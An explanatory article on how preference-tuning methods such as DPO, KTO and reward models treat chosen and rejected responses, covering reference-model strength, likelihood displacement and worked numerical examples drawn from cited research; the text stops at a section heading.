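# How a Model's Strength Changes Which Training Responses Count as Desirable

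## Preference labels, reference models and rewards

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. Developers then train it further on responses to prompts, and many of these responses are labeled as chosen or rejected, or as desirable or undesirable. A response is desirable relative to something else, which may be a second response to the same prompt, a list of requirements, a known correct answer, or what the model in training (the learner, from here on) would have written by itself.

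In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that desirability "is inherently relative to the model", since a response that improves a weak model may be an example of what a stronger model should avoid. They make this point about unpaired data, in which each response is marked good or bad on its own, without a second response beside it. The remark is a brief part of their discussion of related work, and they support it by argument, since all their own experiments use pairs. The journal version appeared in 2025 in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*.

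Suppose a user who wants an explanation asks, "Why does ice float on water?" A weak model might give the cold answer, that ice floats because it is cold. A better model might give the density answer, that ice is less dense than liquid water, which is correct but doesn't explain why ice is less dense. A still better model might give the lattice answer, which adds that the molecules in ice lock into an open lattice, so the same mass takes up more room.

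Training towards the density answer improves a learner that usually gives the cold answer, but it probably makes a learner that usually gives the lattice answer worse. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so raising the probability of the density answer lowers the probability of other responses, and most of the responses the second learner would otherwise give are better. The density answer is the same text in both cases, and a labeller who marks it desirable describes it correctly, even though the mark is a bad training instruction for the second learner. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' claim is about the mark as an instruction, and it seems much stranger than it is when read as a claim about the mark as a description.

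### Imitation, pairs and single labels

Supervised fine-tuning, the oldest way to use a good response, trains the learner to imitate it. Given a prompt and a response, the trainer adjusts the learner so that each successive token of the response (a word or a fragment of one) becomes more probable. For this stage of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and used roughly 13,000 prompts. The learner cannot learn from a response marked as bad, because any text the trainer supplies becomes the target. Using the method therefore assumes that the text is better than what the learner would have produced. That was a reasonable assumption when the learner was GPT-3 and the writers were paid people.

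A preference pair holds more information. It consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a judge has chosen and the other rejected. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank several model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and such rankings can be split into pairs. Pairs are attractive partly because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer themselves, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes fine-tuning on demonstrations as updating the model token by token, whereas preference methods work on whole responses and show the model what to avoid as well as what a better response looks like.

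A competent judge will choose the density answer over the cold answer but reject it in favor of the lattice answer. A response's label in a preference pair therefore depends on the other response, which anyone can look up in the dataset.

An unpaired label lacks that information. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a training method that needs only a prompt, one response and a binary label of desirable or undesirable. They argue that such labels are more abundant, cheaper and quicker to collect than preferences, which is plausible for any product with an approval button. But most academic datasets came as pairs, so for their experiments they split the pairs up and counted every chosen response as desirable and every rejected one as undesirable. They call this "a naive assumption" and expect a more careful conversion to do better. For ratings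 data, they suggest labelling responses above a threshold as desirable and those below it as undesirable.

Under the first conversion, the density answer is labelled desirable or undesirable depending on which answer it was paired with, and the record no longer includes that other answer. Under the second, somebody has to choose the threshold. A threshold that sensibly separates good from bad outputs of one small model could fall below nearly everything a later model writes, so "desirable" would include responses that the later model should move away from. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues have this situation in mind when they object to taking the binary label at face value.

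### Reward models

Labels cover only the responses that somebody has labelled. To score new ones, developers train a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. The standard recipe comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a judge prefers response 1 to response 2 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r_1 − r_2)

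Here r_1 and r_2 are the two scores, and σ is the logistic (or sigmoid) function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a one-point lead gives about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so, as Lambert notes, adding the same number to every response's score leaves each predicted preference unchanged. A reward model trained this way therefore has no natural zero above which a response counts as good. Developers have often shifted the scores to average zero over the dataset, but that zero is a convention based on the dataset and gives no information about any particular learner. Lambert also describes outcome reward models, which predict whether a response ends in a correct answer. Their labels have a fixed meaning,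 but only for questions that have a right answer to check against.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the learner then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Trainers commonly subtract a baseline, an estimate of the learner's current performance, from each score. The result, called the advantage, measures how much better or worse the response is than that baseline. Trainers also penalise the learner for drifting away from a frozen copy of itself. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. It keeps the learner producing the kinds of text that the reward model scores accurately, and it stops the learner from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

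### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues showed how to get by without the separate reward model. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization or DPO, trains the learner on preference pairs directly, and it uses the learner's own probabilities to define a reward. For a prompt x and a response y, the log-ratio reward is

r(x, y) = β · log( π_learner(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

π_learner(y | x) is the probability that the learner, at the current point in training, produces y when given x. π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the reference model, whose parameters stay frozen throughout. The logarithm is positive if the learner has become more likely than the reference model to produce y, and negative if it has become less likely. β is a positive number that the trainer sets in advance; D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, for instance, use 0.1. A larger β magnifies the effect of the same shift in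 probability, so the loss levels off sooner and the learner ends up closer to the reference model.

The word "reward" can mislead here because it refers to a log-ratio, which measures how far a response's probability has moved from the reference model's. In DPO, these log-ratios match the underlying reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, once the learner has reached the best possible trade-off between reward and drift. When training starts from the reference model, the cold answer and the lattice answer both have a reward of exactly zero at the start.

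The loss for one pair, the quantity that training makes smaller, is

loss = −log σ( r_chosen − r_rejected )

where r_chosen and r_rejected are the log-ratio rewards of the two responses. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with log-ratios in place of a reward model's scores. The minus sign and the logarithm turn "make the recorded choice probable" into a number to minimise. Take the density answer as chosen, the cold answer as rejected and β at 0.1. At the first step both rewards are zero, σ gives one half, and the loss is about 0.693. If the learner later doubles the probability of the density answer and halves that of the cold answer, the rewards become roughly +0.069 and −0.069, and the loss drops to about 0.626. The drop comes entirely from the gap between the two rewards. (Anchored losses, the remedy that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose, also fix whether each response's own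 probability should rise or fall.)

### Who wrote the responses

The formula works for any pair of responses, regardless of where they came from. Researchers call responses on-policy if they come from the learner and off-policy if they come from elsewhere; "policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model that acts. Lambert explains that, strictly, on-policy data must come from the learner's current version. People who work on preference tuning also count responses from the version just before preference training began.

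Most of the comparisons in the InstructGPT work used responses from the team's own supervised models, so they were on-policy in the loose sense. The DPO recipe also starts by sampling responses from the reference model and having people label them. But Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that in practice one would rather reuse a public dataset than collect a new one, and public datasets usually contain responses from other models. When the model that wrote the responses is unavailable, they first fine-tune a reference model on the chosen responses to make it more like the model that wrote them.

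Reuse has since become normal. Lambert describes most of the popular datasets for DPO and its relatives as synthetic, with a frontier model choosing the preferred and rejected responses from other models' outputs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues took 32,000 prompts from one such dataset, UltraFeedback, to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They found that models weaker than Llama had written about 80 percent of the chosen responses. By "weaker" they mean a lower Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a ranking built from thousands of human votes between pairs of responses. Many of the chosen responses are therefore likely to be worse than Llama's own, but the share need not be 80 percent, because the rating is an average over many prompts and a model with a low rating can still write the best available answer to a particular one.

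### Reference model, comparison model, judge

Other models can have three different roles in the learner's training. These roles are easy to confuse, partly because one model may have more than one.

The reference model contributes only one thing to the DPO loss, a probability for each response in the dataset. It does not grade the responses and need not have written them. Trainers can even compute all its probabilities before training and then unload it, which Lambert says halves peak memory use. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the penalty on drift also comes from the reference model, since the DPO loss has no separate term for it. The reference model is usually the learner itself as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, though a trainer may substitute another. Its strength matters through the probabilities it assigns, which determine where the reward is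 zero and which changes count as drift. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, worry that the reference model can limit how much DPO improves the learner, because the loss keeps the learner close to the model that training is meant to improve on.

A comparison model is any other model whose responses set the standard for the learner's. The models that wrote the responses in UltraFeedback, for example, are comparison models for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The DPO formula doesn't include their probabilities or ratings, but their strength affects training through the responses they contribute to the dataset. A weak comparison model can fill the chosen column with answers worse than those the learner could already write.

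The judge that supplies the label may be a person, a reward model or another language model. The label's quality depends on how well the judge can tell good responses from bad ones. A judge that cannot follow the physics of ice may rank the density answer above the lattice answer, or go by surface features. Lambert mentions that models such as GPT-4 have favoured longer responses and responses resembling their own. A stronger judge should make fewer of these errors, but it cannot improve the responses it is given. If both are mediocre, the chosen response will be mediocre even when the ranking is correct.

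D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give several of these jobs to GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model much stronger than their learner. For one dataset, it judges pairs of responses that Llama wrote. For another, it revises a Llama response, and the revision becomes the chosen one. For a third, it writes the chosen response from scratch. That response is labeled "chosen" because GPT-4-turbo wrote it, without a judge comparing the two responses.

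## Why a preference pair does not say which way to move the model

A preference pair shows which of two responses is better, but not how either compares with what the learner would have written. In an example from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, the chosen responses in a dataset usually score 8 out of ten, the rejected ones 6, and the learner's own responses 9. Training that makes the chosen responses more probable may then make the learner worse, even though every label is correct.

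Researchers have warned that naive training on UltraFeedback could make Llama-3-8B-Instruct worse, because weaker models wrote about 80 percent of the dataset's chosen responses. D'Oosterlinck points out in *Addressing Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* that a strong model can still learn something from comparing two responses that are both worse than its own. But several quite different changes to the model would all make it rank the chosen response above the rejected one, and some of those changes are harmful.

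### Three ways to lower the loss

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratio rewards, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the loss. The loss falls if the chosen response becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable, as intuition suggests. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues note that it also falls if both become more probable and the chosen response's probability rises by the larger factor, or if both become less probable and the rejected response's probability falls by the larger factor.

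In the ice example, the loss fell to 0.626 when the density answer doubled in probability and the cold answer halved. Multiplying the density answer's probability by eight and the cold answer's by two also gives 0.626. So does halving the density answer's probability and dividing the cold answer's by eight, although the learner is then half as likely to give the answer the judge chose.

Real training runs can also widen the gap between chosen and rejected responses by nearly the same amount, yet differ in whether the chosen responses become more or less likely. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on human preference data from Anthropic and measured changes in log-probability, where one unit is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. Their method, Gate-DPO, weakens the push against rejected responses that are already improbable. One version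 of it widened the gap by 8.48 units, as did IPO, a relative of DPO, but the chosen responses gained 1.17 units with Gate-DPO and lost 0.95 with IPO. DPO after extra supervised fine-tuning produced a similar gap of 8.86, but the chosen responses lost 12.20 units.

The weight that DPO gives each pair doesn't settle the direction either. The gradient of the loss, which determines each training step, is

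gradient = −w · ( ∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected) ), with w = β · σ( r_rejected − r_chosen )

When the learner starts as the reference model, every reward is zero, σ(0) is one half, and w is β/2 for every pair in the dataset. The weight is the same whether both responses are excellent or both are terrible, and whether or not the reference model ranks them correctly. The resulting changes to the model still differ in size, because the gradients of the log-probabilities differ from pair to pair. Later in training, w shrinks for pairs whose reward gap has widened, but this adjustment depends on how far the learner has moved since the start, not on how good the responses are relative to the learner's own.

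### A worked example

Suppose a strong learner has three possible responses to a prompt. It gives a 10/10 response with probability 0.6, the chosen response (8/10) with probability 0.2 and the rejected response (6/10) with probability 0.2, so its average score is 8.8. A weak learner has the same probabilities, but its most likely response scores 4/10, so its average is 5.2. The table shows three possible updates, listing the probabilities of the most likely, chosen and rejected responses in that order.

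| Update | Probabilities afterwards | Strong learner's average | Weak learner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Chosen gains from rejected | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| Chosen gains from likeliest | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Chosen and rejected both lose to likeliest | 0.84, 0.12, 0.04 | 9.6 | 4.56 |

Each update raises the odds of the chosen response relative to the rejected one from 1 to 3. If the learner starts as the reference model and β is 0.1, each update lowers the DPO loss from 0.693 to 0.640.

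Moving probability from the rejected response to the chosen one raises either learner's average by 0.2 points, because the rest of the learner's behaviour stays the same. The trainer needs only the judge's ranking to know that this move helps. Moving probability from the likeliest response to the chosen one lowers the strong learner's average by 0.8 points and raises the weak learner's by 1.6. (The rejected response stays at 0.2 in that row. If it rises too, giving 0.12, 0.66 and 0.22, the averages are 7.8 and 7.08, so the strong learner still loses and the weak one still gains.) Moving probability out of the pair raises the strong learner's average by 0.8 points and lowers the weak learner's by 0.64.

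A short formula covers all of these cases. At odds of 3 to 1, the pair as a whole averages 7.5. If m is the pair's combined probability and q is the average score of everything else the learner might write, then

average score = 7.5 · m + q · (1 − m)

A larger m helps when q is below 7.5 and hurts when q is above it. The threshold is 7.5 rather than 8 because the rejected response still has a quarter of the pair's probability. The pair's labels don't include q, which depends entirely on the learner.

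Training can also change q, so lowering the probability of both responses can make a strong learner worse. In the last row of the table, the pair loses 0.24 of probability, all of which goes to the 10/10 response. If it went instead to a 2/10 response that the learner had never given before, the strong learner's average would be 7.68, more than a point below where it started, and the DPO loss would still be 0.640. Splitting the freed probability between the 10/10 and 2/10 responses leaves the learner worse than before if the 2/10 response gets more than about 42 percent of it. Anchored losses such as APO can require the probabilities of both responses in a pair to fall, but they don't specify which responses should become more likely.

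### Likelihood displacement

DPO often makes both responses less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They define it as occurring when training reduces both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They call it benign if the responses that become more probable are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

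The direction can change within a single training run. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked held-out pairs from four datasets and found that DPO at first gave high rewards, like a loss built to raise the chosen response, and then low rewards for the rest of training, like a loss built to lower both responses. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) reproduced a rise and fall in a toy network with 4 prompts and 10 possible responses, two of which never appeared in the training pairs. The chosen responses gained probability early on. Later, both the chosen and rejected responses lost probability, which shifted to the two unseen responses.

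This looks odd at first, since the gradient above pushes the chosen response up. But a language model doesn't have a separate dial for each response. The same parameters produce all of them, so pushing the rejected response down also disturbs the chosen one. Write g_c and g_r for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. One small training step changes the chosen response's log-probability by roughly

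step size · w · ( g_c · g_c − g_c · g_r )

The first product is the upward push on the chosen response's probability, and the second is the spillover from the rejected response. If the two responses depend on the parameters in similar ways and the rejected one has the larger gradient, the spillover is larger than the push and the chosen response becomes less likely.

Early explanations covered parts of this. According to Razin and colleagues, Pal and colleagues (2024) attributed the problem to pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one text into the other. Pal and colleagues' method, DPO-Positive, adds a loss term that helps keep up the chosen response's probability. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) gave a theoretical account without experiments in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*. They measured each response's probability relative to the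 reference model and found that once these ratios separate, the loss is more sensitive to the rejected response. If the chosen response's ratio has doubled and the rejected one's has halved, the slope for the rejected response is four times as steep. That could explain why DPO teaches a model to avoid bad answers faster than it teaches it to give good ones, but it doesn't by itself make the chosen response's probability fall. The asymmetry also disappears when the slopes are taken with respect to log-probabilities, because both responses then get the same weight w.

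Razin and colleagues tested similarity more directly with their CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). The score adds up the learner's internal vectors across the positions in each response, takes the inner product of the chosen and rejected totals, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen total. It has the form of the comparison above, with internal vectors in place of gradients. The researchers trained models separately on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher the score, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell, and with the lowest scores it rose. Edit distance did not predict the result. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one, which fits the spillover account because a longer response contributes more terms to the inner product.

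The score uses the learner's own internal vectors, so the same pair may displace probability in one model and not in another. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also links displacement to similarity in the model's representations, and suggests that such pairs may still hold useful information that losses based on the gap can't use well. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, object that none of the proposed causes explains displacement across the whole family of losses.

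Displacement may come partly from the DPO loss itself, not only from the path that training takes. The usual derivation of DPO penalises drift from the reference model over all possible responses. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that penalising drift only on the responses in the dataset leads to the same loss. Any optimum of that objective leaves those responses with at most 1/e, or about 37 percent, of their reference probability. The proof assumes that some response outside the dataset earns at least as high a reward as those in it, which they consider a mild assumption because a dataset usually contains only two responses per prompt. The result describes what the loss permits, and a particular training run may stop well before reaching such an optimum.

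### Where the probability goes

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a squeezing effect that partly explains why a preference pair does not determine which way to move the model. A language model gives each possible output a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. In the simplest case, a training step that pushes one output down raises the raw score of every other output in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely output gains most. If the output pushed down was already very improbable, lowering it frees almost no probability, so the most likely output must gain at the expense of the others, which may include the chosen response. With standard DPO on Pythia-410M, Mouiche and Bahi found that rejected responses fell by 26.35 log units and chosen ones by 11.90, while the model's most likely outputs rose by 5.85.

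Pairs written by other models should be especially prone to squeezing, because their responses start out improbable. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that all the responses from other models had low probability under Llama. Yan and colleagues argue that squeezing affects on-policy pairs less, because their rejected responses start with more probability, which takes longer to run out. Squeezing corresponds to the last row of the table. It would help a learner whose most likely response is also its best, but it would make the weak learner's 4/10 response even more likely.

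The probability can also move to a response with the opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues trained three small models on single prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-word answers. On average over ten runs, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 and sharply raised that of "Yes". According to their analysis, the words that gain the most probability are those whose vectors align with the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. Subtracting "Never" from "No" removes much of what the two have in common, and the remainder can point towards a word that means the opposite. Because the models were trained on a single prompt with one-word answers, neither long responses nor conflicts between training examples can explain the result.

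Displacement is still often harmless. Razin and colleagues infer this from DPO's success in training models to follow general instructions. Im and colleagues offer a reason. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a large drop in one token can make the whole response look suppressed while the model remains quite likely to write something very similar. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens' log-probabilities moved by less than 2.5 units during DPO, but the token that fell most in a response typically fell by about 10, making it about 22,000 times less likely. Im and colleagues' remedy penalises changes in the pair's combined probability, adjusted for length, which favours the one update in the table that helped both learners.

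Keeping the chosen response probable is not enough either. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often trained models beat GPT-3.5-Turbo and found that raising the likelihood of the chosen responses did not consistently improve performance. A model that already writes better responses than the chosen ones would show the same pattern.

The harm is clearer when both responses in the pair are good and the alternatives outside it are bad. Afanasyev and Iov (2026) say in *SLIME* that losses based on the gap between chosen and rejected responses can make a model "unlearn" valid syntax and reasoning. Rejected responses are often fluent and partly correct, so suppressing them hard can damage abilities the model also needs to produce the chosen ones.

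Razin and colleagues found a more serious case when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two responses per request from the model, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not, with refusals preferred. Llama was already fairly good at refusing, so both responses were refusals for over 70 percent of the requests. DPO then lowered its refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, even though they were training it only to refuse. The same procedure lowered the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model, from 80.5 to 54.8 percent.

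Sampling on-policy did not prevent the drop in refusals and may have contributed to it, since a model that usually refuses will mostly produce pairs of similar refusals. A model that refused about half the time would produce more pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer, and those tend to have lower similarity scores. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, DPO raised the refusal rate. Adding a supervised term for the chosen response also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less than filtering did.

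## How the frozen reference model's strength enters the loss

The DPO loss contains the reference model's probabilities for both responses in a pair, so swapping in a stronger or weaker reference changes the loss even when the learner and the data stay the same. The effect is easier to see if the two responses are compared under each model separately, as Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *sDPO*, do when they rearrange the formula. Let

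m = log π_learner(chosen) − log π_learner(rejected)

m_ref = log π_ref(chosen) − log π_ref(rejected)

The loss for the pair is then

loss = −log σ( β · (m − m_ref) )

Here m is the learner's margin and m_ref is the reference model's margin. A positive margin means that the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, that is, it ranks the pair correctly. Both margins are in nats (natural-log units), so a margin of four nats means the chosen response is about 55 times as probable as the rejected one.

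The loss is 0.693 when the learner's margin m equals the reference margin, and lower when m is larger. Suppose β is 0.1 and the learner assigns the two responses equal probability, so m is zero. If the reference model assigns the rejected response a log-probability 4 nats higher than the chosen one, the loss is −log σ(0.4), or 0.513. If it instead assigns the chosen response a log-probability 4 nats higher, with the same learner, responses and label, the loss is −log σ(−0.4), or 0.913, and the pair's weight in the gradient is about 50% larger (0.060 instead of 0.040).

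A learner that starts as a copy of its reference has the same margin as the reference on every pair. To lower the loss to 0.513, it must raise that margin by 4 nats. A learner that starts at −4 reaches this loss at 0, where it is indifferent between the two responses, while one that starts at +4 must reach +8. A learner whose reference already ranked the pair correctly must therefore rank it more decisively to reach the same loss.

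Measuring the learner's margin against the reference's is useful when the reference ranks the pair correctly. The learner's starting ranking doesn't lower the loss, and if training on other pairs reduces its margin below the reference's, this pair's weight rises and pushes the margin back up. When the reference ranks the pair incorrectly, the loss can be low while the learner still ranks the worse response higher.

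### How often reference models rank pairs correctly

Reference models rank about half of the response pairs incorrectly on many preference datasets. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) sampled 1,000 examples from each of several datasets and checked which response in each pair various open models gave the higher probability. On the test split of Anthropic's dialogue data, every model they list ranked between 45.5 and 46.7 percent of pairs correctly. Llama-2-7B scored 46.3 percent, barely above the 46.0 percent of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019.

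Length explains part of this, since longer responses tend to be less probable and chosen responses tend to be longer. When Chen and colleagues corrected for length, the scores on the same data rose to between 49.5 and 52.9 percent, which is close to chance. On the training split of another dataset, built from Reddit posts, the same correction raised most models from about 35 percent to between 56 and 60. A negative reference margin often means that the better response is longer, and is weak evidence of how well the reference model could compare the two answers for a user. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses didn't help much, since it gives a model no information about how they compare with the rejected ones.

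The reference model's errors can also be large. Kim and colleagues measured an average reference margin of −38.6 nats on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, using a fine-tuned model with 10.7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues prove that the learner ranks a pair correctly if and only if its loss on that pair is at or below −log σ(−β · m_ref), where m_ref is the reference margin. With β at 0.1, that threshold is 0.513 when the reference is wrong by 4 nats and about 0.021 when it is wrong by 38.6.

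Even perfect training may not get there. If a share α of raters prefer the chosen response, and their preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the optimum of the DPO objective is

m = m_ref + (1/β) · log( α / (1 − α) )

When three quarters of raters agree and β is 0.1, the second term is about 11 nats. This raises a margin of −4 to about +7, but raises a margin of −38.6 only to about −27.6. Lowering β to 0.01 makes the term ten times larger, which is enough to reverse both rankings.

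Chen and colleagues also tracked the rankings while training GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B with DPO, using three random seeds for each model. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the initially wrong rankings when the held-out loss was lowest. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening margins that were already positive.

### When training eases off too early

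Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call one consequence premature satisfaction. In their example, β is 1, the reference margin is −3 and the learner's margin has risen to −1. The learner still prefers the rejected response, but its margin is now 2 nats above the reference margin, so the pair's weight (leaving out the factor β) has dropped from 0.5 to 0.119. With a reference margin of zero, the weight would be 0.731.

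How much this matters depends on β. At 0.1, the two weights in the example would be nearly the same, 0.45 and 0.52. But if the learner had risen from −38.6 to −10, its weight would be about 0.05, compared with 0.73 under a neutral reference, even though the rejected response would still be about 22,000 times as likely as the chosen one.

Yuan and colleagues propose HyPO, which replaces the reference model's margin, m_ref, with zero whenever it is negative and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. They report an average relative improvement of 41.2 percent over DPO on two instruction-following benchmarks, with Mistral and Llama models. They argue that a better reference model alone would not solve the problem, because a Llama-3-8B model already trained on preferences still had negative margins on about 45 percent of UltraFeedback's training pairs.

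It is less obvious that a learner should rank every pair correctly. A user's prompt doesn't make the model choose between the two responses in the dataset, and it may be very unlikely to write either. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate (how often a judge prefers the model's answers to another model's) rose together early in training, but that win rate fell later while ranking accuracy kept rising. Liu and colleagues saw something similar when they varied β for a fine-tuned Mistral-7B. Lowering it from 0.01 to 0.005 raised ranking accuracy on held-out pairs from 60.5 to 70.4 percent, but the score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 16.25 to 12.36. (AlpacaEval 2 has GPT-4 compare a model's answers with GPT-4's own on about 800 instructions, and the scores given here correct for its preference for long answers.)

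Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, take nearly the opposite approach to HyPO. They describe the reference as a way to weight the data, and they want pairs that conflict with a good reference to get less weight. They train the learner once, make the trained model the reference, and then restart training from the original learner on the same pairs. With Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B models, this added an average of 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.6 on Arena-Hard, another benchmark judged by a model.

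Both methods may work because their negative margins mean different things. A low margin under an untrained reference can come from length or unfamiliar wording, so there is little reason to let it weaken training. If the margin is still low after a full round of training on that pair, the pair may be too hard for the learner, or its label may be wrong. Neither set of experiments tests this explanation directly.

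### Replacing the reference with a stronger model

To test whether a stronger reference helps, Liu and colleagues varied the reference while keeping the learner and the data fixed. They trained two learners, fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B (the second is called Tulu-2-7B), on about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They used three references for each: the learner itself, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (which scores 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2), and Llama-3-70B-Instruct (34.40). The table gives the best AlpacaEval 2 score across several values of β.

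| Learner | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral-Instruct as reference | Llama-3-70B as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu-2-7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

A stronger reference model does not always give better results. Llama-3-70B, the strongest reference, was a slightly worse reference for Mistral-7B than the untrained learner. Mistral-Instruct helped Mistral-7B a lot but left Tulu below its starting score, and at β of 0.1 or less it made Tulu degenerate. Liu and colleagues suspect that the reference has to resemble the learner, since each learner did best with a reference from its own family. The evidence for this is weak because it covers only two learners and two references, and the gain for Tulu is only 0.71 points.

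The best β was also much higher with a suitable stronger reference, at 1.0 instead of 0.01 or 0.02. This makes sense because a larger β keeps the learner closer to the reference, and staying close to a stronger related model can itself improve the learner. Mistral-7B scored 20.25, almost the same as its reference, so some of the gain may have come from matching the reference's preferences between responses.

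Kim and colleagues ran a similar comparison on UltraFeedback with two other Mistral-based learners, scoring them by their average on four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. After DPO, one learner scored 68.87 with itself as the reference, 67.86 with a 70-billion-parameter reference, and 70.13 with a 7-billion-parameter reference that had already been through DPO. The small DPO-trained reference was also the best for the other learner, which scored 69.72 with it and 68.90 with the large one. The small model's earlier preference training seems to have mattered more than size, although the model may also have suited the learners better.

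Kim and colleagues warn against using an off-the-shelf model as the reference, because it may have trained on the same pairs. After their own model trained on the cleaned UltraFeedback data, its average margin on those pairs was +84.35. A learner starting at −38.6 would be 123 nats below that. With β at 0.1, σ would be so close to one that nearly every such pair would have the same weight, and the reference would no longer help distinguish between pairs.

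Pan and colleagues nevertheless use a reference trained on the same pairs and report gains. Liu and colleagues had earlier tried essentially the same procedure on Mistral-7B, but the score rose only from 16.24 to 16.75. A trained reference can evidently help, but the size of its margins after training probably matters, and none of these experiments isolates that effect.

### Updating the reference during training

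A trainer can also let the reference improve along with the learner. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) proposed trust-region DPO, which does this with either a hard or a soft update. A hard update copies the learner into the reference every so many steps. A soft update blends a fraction of the learner's parameters into the reference at every step.

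After a hard update, the learner's and reference's margins are equal again, and every pair returns to its starting loss and weight. If the learner's margin on a pair has risen from −4 to 0, it now has to exceed 0, and the pair counts fully again even if training on it had eased off. The drawback is that the learner is tied less closely to the original model. Gorbatovski and colleagues accept this because they think the fixed reference contributes to likelihood displacement, and in a toy problem their updates moved less probability to responses outside the data.

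For a Llama-3-8B model fine-tuned on chat data, DPO scored 18.2 on AlpacaEval 2, while the soft and hard updates scored 27.3 and 27.7. The gains were smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a stronger learner trained on its own responses. It scored 40.3 with DPO, 43.5 with soft updates and 42.8 with hard updates. On Arena-Hard, the hard update made almost no difference for this model (32.4 against 32.6 for DPO). Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO figures from an earlier paper whose setup they copied, so differences between the training runs could explain some of the gap. Their own side-by-side comparisons on Pythia models were more mixed. In dialogue comparisons against DPO, soft updates won 42.4 percent and lost 32.4 percent with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but won 35.0 percent and lost 40.6 percent with the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

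Kim and colleagues update the reference only between datasets. Their method, stepwise DPO (sDPO), trains on one chunk of the preference data, then uses the resulting model as both learner and reference for the next chunk. The first chunk was about 12,000 pairs from the OpenOrca dataset, and the second was the cleaned UltraFeedback data. Training on the first raised the average reference margin on the second from −38.6 to −25.1. The final model averaged 74.31 on the four benchmarks, compared with 72.67 for ordinary DPO on all the data at once, and most of that gain came from the truthfulness test.

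Splitting the same data at random lowered the average to 72.56, slightly below ordinary DPO. The random version also updated its reference between chunks, so the update alone can't explain the gain. Much of the gain must come from putting the easier dataset first.

### Dropping the reference

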